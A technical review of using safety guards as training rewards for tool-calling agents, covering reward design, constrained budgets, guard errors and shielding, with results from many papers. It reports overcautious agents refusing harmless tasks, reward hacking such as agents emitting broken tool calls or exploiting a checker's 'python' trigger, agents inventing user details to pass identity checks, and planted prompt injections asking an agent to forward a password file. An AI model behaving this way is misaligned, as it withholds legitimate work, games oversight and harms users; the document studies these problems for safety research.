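A trajectory-level reward gives one number to the whole task. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train agents that call tools, with four attempts per task. They used the reward to adjust the probability of everything the agent wrote, including its plans, tool calls and final answer, but excluded the text that tools returned. In the email case, this exclusion keeps training from changing how likely the model is to write the stranger's message.

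A single score can hide the point at which an agent went wrong. One agent might ignore the stranger's instruction immediately, while another opens the password file, prepares the email and stops just before sending it. Both finish without a leak, so they might get the same score. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a language model compare every pair of attempts and choose the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earned one point for each win and half a point for each tie, so the best of four attempts could earn up to three points.

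In a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, this method led to more refusals of harmful tasks than scoring each attempt separately (87% versus 79%), and attacks planted in tool results succeeded less often (33% versus 44%). But a ranking only shows which attempts were better than others, so if the agent leaks the passwords in all four attempts, the least harmful leak still gets a positive advantage.

With a step-level guard, a developer can instead assign the cost to a particular call. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes the standard framework for this, a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost and later costs count for less. Suppose a cost loses 10% of its weight for each step between an action and the violation. If the agent opens the inbox, reads the stranger's message, forwards the file and writes the summary,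 the costs of these actions are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. The harmless summary is not penalized for the earlier leak, whereas a trajectory-level penalty would apply to it in full.

Opening the inbox still has a cost in this attempt, but as with trajectory-level rewards, a comparison with safe attempts can largely cancel it.

A developer who wants one number for the task also has to combine the step-level verdicts. If a trajectory counts as unsafe when the guard flags any call, false alarms accumulate. A guard that wrongly flags 5% of safe calls, independently of one another, will flag at least one call in 64% of safe tasks with twenty calls. Even at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, a third of safe tasks with a hundred calls would contain a false alarm.

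Averaging the verdicts avoids this accumulation but dilutes serious violations. One leak in a hundred calls would add only 0.01 to the average cost. The training method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) sums the environment's costs but averages the scores from a vision-language model.

### Adding or multiplying safety and task success

A developer also needs to reward the agent for doing its job. In the next table, each attempt in a different group of four earns one point if it finishes the summary and one if it avoids a leak, assuming the guard makes no errors. The developer can add or multiply the points.

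| Attempt | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, no leak | 2 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Summary and leak | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refusal, no leak | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Leak, no summary | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

Adding the guard's verdict to task success gives a refusal the same reward as a completed task with a leak. If safety counts twice as much, the refusal's advantage rises to +0.45 and that of the summary with a leak falls to −0.45. This discourages the leak but also encourages refusal, at least until the agent finds the safe summary often enough. *AgentDoG 1.5* also combines a guard's verdict with task success, and the safety weight determines how much the verdict counts relative to task success.

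Multiplying the task reward by the guard's verdict removes any reward for completing the task unsafely. However, it also gives a refusal the same zero reward as a leak, and if no attempt in a group is both safe and successful, they all get zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) got poor results from multiplying rule checks into the score when they trained a model to plan driving routes. The score fell to zero if a route broke any of several rules, such as the rule against causing a collision. Training with GRPO directly on this score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real driving scenes. Treating most of the same rules as separate limits raised it to 0.774.

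A gate is a compromise between the two methods. In *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which trains models that process images and text, a response that scores below a safety threshold earns a reward of one fifth of its safety score. Task success and helpfulness count only above the threshold. Unsafe responses can still earn different rewards, so the model can learn which are less unsafe. Developers can also drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them.

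### Safety as a budget

A safety weight is hard to choose in advance because its effect depends on how much reward the agent can gain by breaking the rules. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, notes that with a fixed penalty, training can still favor a high-reward attempt that exceeds the intended limit. Constrained training sets the limit directly and adjusts the penalty during training.

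Let J_R be the average task reward, J_C the average safety cost and d the budget, meaning the highest acceptable average cost. If each flagged attempt costs 1 and every other attempt costs 0, a budget of 0.02 allows the guard to flag 2% of attempts. Training then looks for a policy that maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

while the penalty weight λ, which cannot be negative, adjusts in response. After each batch of attempts,

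λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the guard flags more than the budget allows, λ rises and each flagged attempt costs more. If the agent stays under the budget, λ falls.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that the reward for a single attempt with task reward r and cost c becomes r − λc. The weight λ is therefore the amount of task reward that a flagged attempt loses. When λ is 0.5, an agent that completes the summary and leaks the file earns 0.5, more than the 0 it would earn by refusing. When λ is 2, the same leak earns −1, so refusing is better.

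The budget limits average cost, so it does not guarantee that any particular attempt is safe. Du and colleagues note that many methods use the average because a limit on every possible response would be hard to enforce with neural networks. With yes-or-no costs, the budget also counts a leaked password the same as a minor breach.

Another problem is that the penalty weight λ can have no effect when this method is combined with GRPO. Suppose all four attempts complete the summary and the guard flags one of them. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.58 for each unflagged attempt and −1.73 for the flagged one, whether λ is 0.01 or 10.

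Girgis and colleagues avoid this by calculating separate advantages for task reward and cost, then multiplying the cost advantage by its weight λ. In the example, the penalty now grows with λ. They also tested a simple grid world where a simulated agent could step on lava or run down its battery. Mixing the rewards before calculating advantages drove both violations close to zero, even though the budget allowed 1% of each, while separate advantages let the agent use that budget.

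They also helped in the driving experiment. The share of routes that stayed within the drivable area rose from 78.9% before training to 92.8%, compared with 88.7% when the researchers mixed the rewards first. Neither method reached the 99% target, so setting a budget does not ensure that training will meet it. The experiments covered the grid world, driving and school mathematics, but not agents that call tools.

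### When a perfectly safe agent is over budget

If a guard measures the cost, its errors become part of the cost. Let v be the share of attempts that truly break the rules, q the guard's recall and f its false positive rate. The measured cost is

J_C = qv + f(1 − v).

Suppose the budget d is 0.02 and the guard wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts. An agent that never breaks a rule has v = 0, so its measured cost is 0.05. This exceeds the budget by 0.03, so λ rises after every batch, even though the agent has no violations left to remove.

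The result depends on which safe attempts the guard flags. If the 5% it flags are random, no change in the agent's behaviour will reduce them, and the growing penalty will add more and more noise to training. If the false alarms follow a pattern, the agent can reduce its measured cost by avoiding the actions that trigger them.

For example, suppose one task in ten requires a payment tool, and the guard flags half of these safe payments but nothing else. The false positive rate is then 5%. To meet the 2% budget, the agent would have to stop using the payment tool in six out of ten such tasks. The measured cost would fall from 5% to 2%, but the agent would be no safer and would do less of its job. Sensitive tools are a plausible source of such errors because their legitimate uses were the largest group of StepGuard's false alarms.

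Mathematical guarantees for this method do not rule out that outcome. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) cites convergence results that assume a Slater-type condition, roughly that at least one policy stays strictly below the budget. An agent that refuses everything meets this condition if the guard never flags refusals, but no agent can meet it if the guard randomly flags 5% of all attempts, including refusals.

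One remedy is to include the guard's errors in the budget. If the guard catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts, and the developer will accept real violations in 2% of attempts, the budget for flagged attempts should be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.067. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* makes a related adjustment by subtracting a reference level from the model's score before using the score to update λ.

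The correction can also be applied to each verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a formula for correcting rewards. Applied to a guard's cost c, it becomes (c − f)/(q − f). In this example, a flagged attempt has a cost of about 1.12 and an unflagged one about −0.06. For a safe agent, the costs of false alarms and correct passes then average to zero, so λ no longer rises indefinitely. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a similar correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

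A developer can also set a maximum for λ, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This keeps the penalty from growing without limit, but λ will still rise to that maximum if the safe agent remains over budget.

Corrections that use q and f need reliable estimates of both, which may become outdated as the agent learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A similar fall in a guard's recall would make a budget too lenient. For example, with a recall of 50% and no false alarms, an agent could break the rules in 4% of attempts and still meet a measured budget of 2%.

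### Why a blocking threshold may not suit training

A 5% false positive rate matters much less in a group-relative reward without a budget. If the false alarms are random, they lower q − f, the gap in average reward between safe and unsafe attempts, by only 0.05. The same guard could therefore work as a reward even if it measures cost against a budget poorly.

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code illustrates this difference. Its fast first stage alone has a false positive rate of 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for both stages together, but q − f is almost the same, at about 0.85 and 0.83. Users would prefer the two-stage version because it interrupts far less legitimate work, but both would provide a similar signal for group-relative training if their errors were random. A perfectly safe agent could stay within a 2% budget only with the two-stage version. This comparison is only arithmetic, since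 Anthropic did not train an agent with either version in the reported tests.

Training tasks also contain far more violations than ordinary use. If one deployed call in a thousand is unsafe, and a guard has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 98% of the calls it flags will be safe. A developer would probably raise the threshold to reduce interruptions. If half of the training attempts are unsafe, about 95% of those the same guard flags will be unsafe, and raising the threshold could discard useful verdicts.

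There is some evidence that missed violations do more harm in training than false alarms. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, two sets of random errors weakened the training signal equally, but the final score was 14.6 when most errors accepted wrong programs and 16.0 when most rejected correct ones. The score without errors was 20.8.

Consistent misses can be much worse. In another experiment on arithmetic tasks, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A lower threshold that catches even some of the calendar leaks might therefore prevent an agent from learning to leak that way, but it would also produce more false alarms on legitimate invitations.

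A probability reward avoids choosing a single threshold, but a budget still depends on how high the guard's scores tend to be. Zheng and colleagues found that existing guards range from over-defence to under-defence, so replacing one could put the same agent over or under budget. Even a routine update might matter, because the two versions of Jev that Lee and colleagues compared disagreed on 0.7–1.8% of verdicts, depending on the dataset. That disagreement could use up a large part of a 2% budget.

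## Does training on a guard's verdicts make an agent safer?

The arithmetic so far suggests that even an imperfect guard can provide a usable reward. A few research groups have trained tool-calling agents on a guard's verdicts, or on something close to them. Most of the agents became safer on standard tests, but many also became less useful. In one direct comparison, a guard's verdicts worked no better than a reward based on simple rules.

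### Filtering the examples an agent imitates

*AgentDoG 1.5* first used its guard to filter data. The laboratory needed examples of agents handling risks well, so it had a language model write a harmless task, add a risk to it and then write a safe response. The risk could be in a tool's description, the user's request, a tool call or a tool's result. The guard checked whether the agent in each example recognised the risk, avoided unsafe calls and still attempted the harmless part of the task. About one in eight examples failed this check.

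The laboratory then trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the remaining examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It added 50,000 harmless examples of tool use to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. For comparison, it trained one version on the harmless examples alone and another on the harmless examples plus the unfiltered safety examples. All figures in the table are percentages.

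| Measure | Original model | Harmless examples only | With unfiltered safety examples | With filtered safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm harm score (lower is safer) | 57.5 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 20.3 |
| AgentHarm harmful requests refused | 28.4 | 27.8 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench safe rate | 34.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Agent Security Bench attack success | 90.4 | 85.2 | 34.7 | 23.8 |
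| AgentDojo tasks completed | 77.2 | 36.1 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 49.4 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Function-calling accuracy | 76.0 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 81.1 |

The harm score measures how fully an agent carries out malicious requests, and the safe rate is the share of risky tool-use tasks it handles safely. Function-calling accuracy comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments.

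Filtering helped on most of these measures. The refusal rates work out to 110 of 176 harmful requests without the filter and 132 with it, a large increase from removing an eighth of the safety examples. A plausible reason is that some of the removed examples were labelled "safe" but showed an agent doing something harmful, which the model would have learned to copy. But the laboratory did not try removing an eighth of the examples at random or filtering them with another model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on this particular guard.

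The trained agents also lost much of their ability to finish longer tasks. On AgentDojo, the harmless examples alone caused the loss, so the guard did not cause it. On AgentDyn, the completion rate fell further, from 25% to 6%, when the laboratory added safety examples. An agent that has learned to ignore instructions in tool results may also ignore the helpful ones in AgentDyn.

### Using the guard as a reward

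Reinforcement learning required tasks that the agent could attempt thousands of times. The laboratory had language models write small Python programs that simulate tools and track mock files, emails and other records. Each program uses rules to check whether the agent completed the task. The tasks use 323 tools across 16 domains.

Many of the tasks come in groups of three: an ordinary task, the same kind of task with a planted instruction, and a malicious request. In the email case, the agent might have to summarise a clean inbox, summarise one that contains the stranger's message, and respond to a user who asks it to steal someone's passwords. The laboratory placed related tasks in the same or nearby training batches to limit reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. An agent that refused everything would score well on the malicious request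 but lose reward on the ordinary task.

The agent attempted each task eight times, and the laboratory updated the agent's weights with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a close relative of GRPO. The laboratory excluded attempts with malformed or cut-off tool calls from the updates. A broken call cannot do damage, so a guard might well pass it, and an agent could learn to produce broken calls to earn the safety reward. Excluding these attempts removes that incentive, but it also means the agent is not penalized for breaking a call.

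The reward combines task success, U, with the guard's safety score, S, in a way that depends on the task:

- on ordinary tasks, R = U
- on malicious requests, R = S
- on tasks with planted instructions, R = 0.25·U·S + 0.25·S + 0.5·U.

The guard's verdict therefore has no effect on ordinary tasks. This protects the agent from false alarms during routine work, but it also leaves unsafe shortcuts on these tasks unpenalized.

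The guard's standard prompt calls for a one-word judgment, "safe" or "unsafe", so the simplest reading is that S is either 1 or 0. If U is also 1 or 0, the third formula has four possible results.

| What the agent does with the stranger's message in the inbox | U | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and ignores the instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the summary and forwards the password file | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
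| Does neither | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Forwards the file without writing the summary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the highest reward for finishing the summary without leaking the passwords, but it gets twice as much for finishing the summary and leaking them as for safely doing nothing. This discourages needless refusal, but it can also reinforce leaks. Suppose a very cautious agent does nothing in seven attempts, and in the eighth it writes the summary but also leaks the passwords by forwarding the file. GRPO gives the leak an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven safe attempts −0.38. If one of those seven had instead written the summary safely, its advantage would be +2.5, but the leak would still have +0.5.

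The guard's errors shrink the difference further. On ATBench, the four-billion-parameter guard has 80% recall and a 35% false positive rate. At those rates, a safe summary would earn an average reward of 0.83, and a summary with a leak would earn 0.60.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The laboratory applied reinforcement learning to both the original model and the model it had fine-tuned on filtered examples. The table again gives percentages.

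| Measure | Original model | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm harm score (lower is safer) | 57.5 | 28.5 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| AgentHarm score on harmless tasks | 83.6 | 64.9 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench safe rate | 34.4 | 45.8 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Agent Security Bench attack success | 90.4 | 65.0 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
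| AgentDojo tasks completed | 77.2 | 80.5 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 10.5 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 49.4 | 19.4 | 6.1 | 22.8 |
| AgentDyn attack success | 12.1 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Function-calling accuracy | 76.0 | 67.8 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone improved the original model on every safety measure. It halved the harm score and roughly halved attack success on AgentDojo, where the agent also completed slightly more tasks. On the other tests, the agent became less useful. Its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell by almost 19 points, and it completed fewer than half as many AgentDyn tasks as before.

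Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning recovered some of the lost usefulness and raised the Agent-SafetyBench safe rate by six points, but attacks became more successful on all three benchmarks that measure them. On Agent Security Bench, successful attacks nearly doubled, from about 647 of 2,716 to about 1,271. The laboratory concludes that the combined method improves safety while "guaranteeing general task utility", but the final agent still completed far fewer AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks than the original model.

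Attacks may have succeeded more often because the agent completed more tasks, which gave attackers more chances to misuse it. The fine-tuned agent had completed so few that attackers had little opportunity. The AgentDyn results fit this explanation, since the agent completed 7.5 times as many of the users' tasks under attack as before, while attack success roughly tripled. On AgentDojo, however, task completion under attack rose by only 37% while attack success quadrupled. The reward formula could explain the rest of the increase, because it gives an unsafe success a higher reward than a safe failure. Training another agent with a larger reward for safe failures would have tested this.

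Agarwal and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different reward, based on a language model's comparisons of whole trajectories. Before training, their version of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused 43% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Training reduced this to 19%, but the success rate of attacks planted in tool results rose from 28% to 39%. The trade-off is therefore not limited to one reward formula, and it seems most likely when training starts from an agent that refuses too much.

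### What the AgentDoG training runs leave open

It is hard to tell how much the guard contributed to these results because the laboratory did not train an agent with another judge as the reward, or with the task reward alone. Practice in the simulators could improve an agent's behaviour even without safety verdicts, and training on the task reward alone would have tested this. The simulators' own rules can also distinguish a harmful action from a safe refusal, so they could have provided a safety score without a guard.

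The guard comes in versions from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, and in describing the reward, the laboratory does not say which one it used. On ATBench, the difference between recall and the false positive rate is 0.45 for the four-billion-parameter version but only about 0.21 for the smallest, so the smallest would give a much weaker signal. Using the four-billion-parameter version would raise another question, because the laboratory built it from Qwen3.5-4B, the model it also trained as the agent.

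The way the results were selected may also make reinforcement learning look better than it is. The laboratory saved the agent every 50 steps for up to 400 steps and reported the best version, but did not say how it chose that version. If eight versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be 1.4 standard deviations too high.

A rising guard reward is weak evidence that a model is becoming safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained chat models without tools. The average guard reward on 40 validation prompts rose from about 0.85 after 50 steps to 0.91 after 150, then fell to 0.82 after 300. Tests on separate prompts found no detectable improvement in safety. The AgentDoG results are more convincing in this respect because they come from outside benchmarks, and those that needed a judge used GLM-5.1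 instead of the guard.

The guard's recall on the agent trained on its verdicts is unknown, because the laboratory's runtime trial used a different agent. If each training step covered 32 tasks, a full run included about 100,000 attempts, giving the agent many chances to learn unsafe actions that the guard misses.

### A reward based on fixed rules

A developer can also avoid a guard by labelling every training task in advance. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to generate 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, each labelled benign, malicious or sensitive. A sensitive request, such as one to delete a directory, may be legitimate but could do damage.

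The label determines what the agent must do to earn the reward. For a benign request, it must make a valid tool call without asking for confirmation. For a malicious request, it must refuse and call no tools. For a sensitive request, it must ask the user first. The sandbox then returns a random "yes" or "no", which the agent must obey. When a tool returns a malicious instruction, the agent must warn the user and wait for an answer, as with a sensitive request.

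The researchers could not rely entirely on such rules. At first, they checked for tool calls by looking for the tag that marks one, but the model still tried to invoke tools without writing the tag. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise refusals and required the agent's reply to be classified as one, so part of the reward still depended on a learned judge.

The next table gives results for two models trained on threats from both users and tools. InjecAgent measures how often planted instructions succeed, and its enhanced version uses more forceful ones.

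| Measure | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 14B model, before | 14B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench score (higher is safer) | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | 54.2 | 17.6 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Function-calling accuracy | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Function-calling accuracy, live set | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

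Both models scored above 99 on the researchers' own test of malicious requests, but that test closely resembles the training data, so the public benchmarks are a better guide. They show gains in safety, although asking for confirmation counted as a success on the first three measures. They also show a large loss of accuracy in ordinary function calling, especially for the larger model, despite the paper's claim that utility remains strong.

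Training an agent on only one kind of threat could even make it more vulnerable to the other. When Sha and colleagues trained the larger model only on threats from users, its InjecAgent score, where higher means more vulnerable to planted instructions, rose from 12.4 to 51.4. A guard that misses planted instructions might produce a similar result, because the agent would get no useful training on them.

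### Guard verdicts compared with rules

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same training tasks. One reward followed the rules of Sha and colleagues, with minor changes. Another used Qwen3Guard's verdicts, giving +1 for a safe attempt and −1 for an unsafe one. An unfinished attempt earned −0.5. The paper's own method used a checklist that GPT-5.1 wrote for each task, with separate items for tool choice, tool arguments, the final reply and helpfulness. Programs checked almost all of the items.

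The researchers trained three models with GRPO on 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful and only 118 were benign. "Risk" in the table is the average score on four safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm and InjecAgent, and lower is safer. "Calls" is function-calling accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B risk | Qwen3-8B calls | Qwen3-14B risk | Qwen3-14B calls | GLM-4.7-Flash risk | GLM-4.7-Flash calls |
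|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard's verdict | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Checklist | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

For the two Qwen models, training on the guard's verdict halved the risk score and lowered the function-calling score by three to five points. This is the clearest evidence that a guard's verdict alone can make an agent safer. The result is somewhat surprising, since Qwen3Guard caught fewer than 2% of the unsafe calls in Mou and colleagues' AgentDojo test. The training probably worked because most of the tasks were harmful, and Qwen3Guard was built to recognise harmful requests and replies. Qwen3-8B's AgentHarm score fell from 52.9 to 2.2, while attack success on Agent Security Bench fell only from 91.3% to 67.0%.

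The rules did about as well as the guard on both Qwen models, so the experiment does not show an advantage to using a guard. A guard designed for tool calls might have done better, but Loye and colleagues did not test one. The checklist did best, but the researchers chose its weights by comparing results and did not tune the guard's reward similarly.

On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with either the guard or the rules produced an agent that could no longer call functions. It repeated text or failed to issue calls, and two further training runs with different random seeds also failed. Its risk score still improved, because an agent that cannot call functions rarely does anything unsafe. The guard's reward did not measure usefulness, so a meaningless reply could receive the full +1 as long as it ended properly and the guard found nothing harmful in it. The rules did require a tool call on benign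 tasks, but only 5% of the tasks were benign. The AgentDoG laboratory tried to prevent this kind of collapse by excluding malformed calls.

### Rewarding individual tool calls

These rewards all score a whole attempt. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) also rewards individual calls to a search engine, its agents' only tool. Such agents can be less safe than the models they are built on, because a model that would refuse a harmful question may, when given a search tool, look for relevant documents and summarise them.

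The guard was GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model. It judged the final answer, which earned −1.5 points if unsafe and between 1 and 4 points for helpfulness if safe. It also judged each search query, which earned +1 if safe and −3.5 if unsafe. The researchers multiplied the query rewards by 0.01, so the penalty for an unsafe first query was only 0.035 points. But they applied it at the end of the query, where the learning algorithm could link it to the words that caused it.

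An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained only to answer questions correctly gave unsafe answers to 32.4% of 919 harmful prompts. Training with the safety reward for final answers reduced this to 8.9%, and adding the query reward reduced it to 2.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. With the query reward, the agent searched on 22% of harmful prompts, compared with 42% without it, so some of the improvement may come from searching less rather than searching more safely.

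The query reward had a less consistent effect when the researchers removed the points for helpfulness. On a second set of 313 harmful prompts, adding the query reward without those points raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.2% to 1.6%. With neither the query reward nor the helpfulness points, the agent had mostly stopped searching, and the query reward encouraged it to search again.

GPT-OSS-20B also judged the final test results. Any kind of unsafe answer that it regularly misses would earn a high reward in training and count as safe in the test. Part of the measured reduction could come from the agent learning to satisfy this judge rather than to act safely.

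Zhan and colleagues also tried a runtime check that skipped unsafe searches. On the agent trained only for accuracy, it reduced unsafe answers only from 32.4% to 30.5%, because the agent could still write a harmful answer without those searches. The training reward covered final answers as well as searches, so this result does not show that training is generally more effective than blocking. A runtime check on final answers with the same judge would have reduced the measured rate to almost zero. The researchers did not run the search check on the agent trained for safety, so they could not tell whether it would catch that agent's remaining unsafe searches.

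## What is gained when training and deployment share one guard?

If a developer trains an agent on a guard's verdicts and deploys it behind the same guard, the agent has already practised under the rules it will face, so the guard should block it less often and it should finish more tasks. The developer also has only one set of rules to write, audit and update. A guard small enough to run beside a deployed agent takes little enough compute to score every training attempt. The trained agent should also follow the rules where no guard runs.

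Training and deployment can share a safety specification, so that two models, or a model and an ordinary program, apply the same written rules. They can also share model weights, so that one model gives the verdicts in both roles and makes the same mistakes in each.

### Fewer blocked calls

A runtime check can block an agent's unsafe actions without helping it complete the task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that runtime checks intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After being blocked, agents found other unsafe routes or invented user details to get past an identity check. Runtime checks can also help agents finish tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple checks raised task success by blocking database changes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

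*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) tested whether an agent trained on a runtime check's verdicts needs to be blocked less often. The check was a program that applies fixed rules to each tool call, not a learned guard. For example, one banking rule forbids paying a recipient whom the user never named and who does not appear in the account's records.

Qwen3-8B attempted tasks from three parts of AgentDojo, and Yu replayed each attempt through the gate. Yu then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred attempt at a task more likely relative to the rejected one. Preferred attempts succeeded without a forbidden call, while rejected attempts contained one and were cut off just after it. The table shows results on new tasks with planted instructions.

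| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a forbidden call, gate off | 37.2% | 10.3% |
| Successful attacks, gate off | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| Tasks completed, gate off | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| Attempts in which the gate blocked a call, gate on | 39.2% | 8.8% |

The gate intervened about a fifth as often, and its verdicts accounted for much of the change. Forbidden calls still appeared in 31.9% of attempts when Yu used failed attempts without forbidden calls as the examples to avoid, compared with 22.0% when Yu used successful attacks.

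The evidence that agents finish more tasks is weaker. Turning on the gate lowered the untrained agent's completion rate from 35.5% to 32.2%, so the gate should reduce completion less for an agent that rarely triggers it. But the agent trained to avoid failures without forbidden calls completed 41.0% of tasks with the gate off, slightly more than the agent trained to avoid forbidden calls. Learning which calls to avoid made the agent more compliant but does not seem to have made it better at completing tasks.

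### Shielding, an older form of sharing

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have long used one safety check, called a shield, during both learning and deployment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields for agents in simulated environments.

The developer supplies a model of the environment, a safety rule and a limit on risk, δ. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome. The tool then calculates the risk of taking action a in state s:

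risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

The sum is over every possible next state s′. P is the probability of reaching that state, and m(s′) is the probability of breaking the rule from there if the agent makes the safest possible choices. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most δ. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky ones.

Suppose an agent must take two steps across ice, and each step has a 10% chance of sliding it one tile toward a lava pit. If it starts beside the pit, either slip is fatal, so the risk is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. If it starts one tile farther away, it would have to slip twice, so the risk is 0.1², or 0.01. A risk limit of 0.01 permits only the second route, and a limit of 0.001 permits neither.

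A shield can remove unsafe options before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer used a shield of the first kind in a similar environment with lava and slippery tiles. Over five training runs for each setting, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

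A learned guard generalises from examples, so it may misjudge kinds of action they did not cover, and an agent in training can drift toward those actions. A shield, by contrast, calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model, so the agent cannot find an action within that model whose risk the shield underestimates.

This guarantee depends on the model and the rule. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may still break the rule if the model does not match the real environment. TempestPy also must list every state individually, which limits it to small environments.

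Shielding is harder to apply to tool-using agents, partly because no one can list every state of an inbox. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes other difficulties: a check may depend on fallible judgments, some actions are irreversible, and untrusted text can influence what the agent proposes. Some of shielding's rigour does carry over, as *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its procedure for admitting tool calls correctly applies a set of formal rules. But that proof cannot show that the rules cover every way to leak a password file. Shielding therefore supports sharing a precise specification, but gives little reason to share a learned guard's weights.

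### Rules that hold where no guard runs

Experiments with shields also test whether an agent still behaves safely once the shield is removed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a two-player version of Snake. With the shield on during play, a simple agent trained under it won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54. For a more capable neural-network agent, training under the shield made almost no difference (906 wins in 1,000 games, compared with 913 without shielded training).

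With the shield off, the neural-network agent trained under it won 698 games, while the agent trained without it won 870. The shield had prevented collisions during training, so the agent had little chance to learn to avoid them. Penalising the agent whenever the shield blocked an action raised its wins to 776.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found a larger effect with a simulated drone and a filter that corrected unsafe commands. Training with the filter raised the drone's score under the filter from 200 to 214, out of a possible 250, but that controller scored only 31 when the filter was removed. A controller trained with a penalty ten times larger for needing a correction scored 211 with or without the filter, although it still broke some safety limits without it.

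In a further test on a real drone, flown with the filter on, a controller trained with neither the filter nor any penalty scored 264 out of 375. One trained with the filter scored 316, and one trained without it but penalised for breaking the limits the filter enforces scored 312. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from learning the limits rather than from practising with that particular filter.

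Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents stayed safe after initial training under a shield, so a developer could later switch off a shield that was too cautious. The difference may lie in the tasks, but the Snake and drone results suggest that blocking alone does not train agents well and that the verdict also has to affect the agent's reward.

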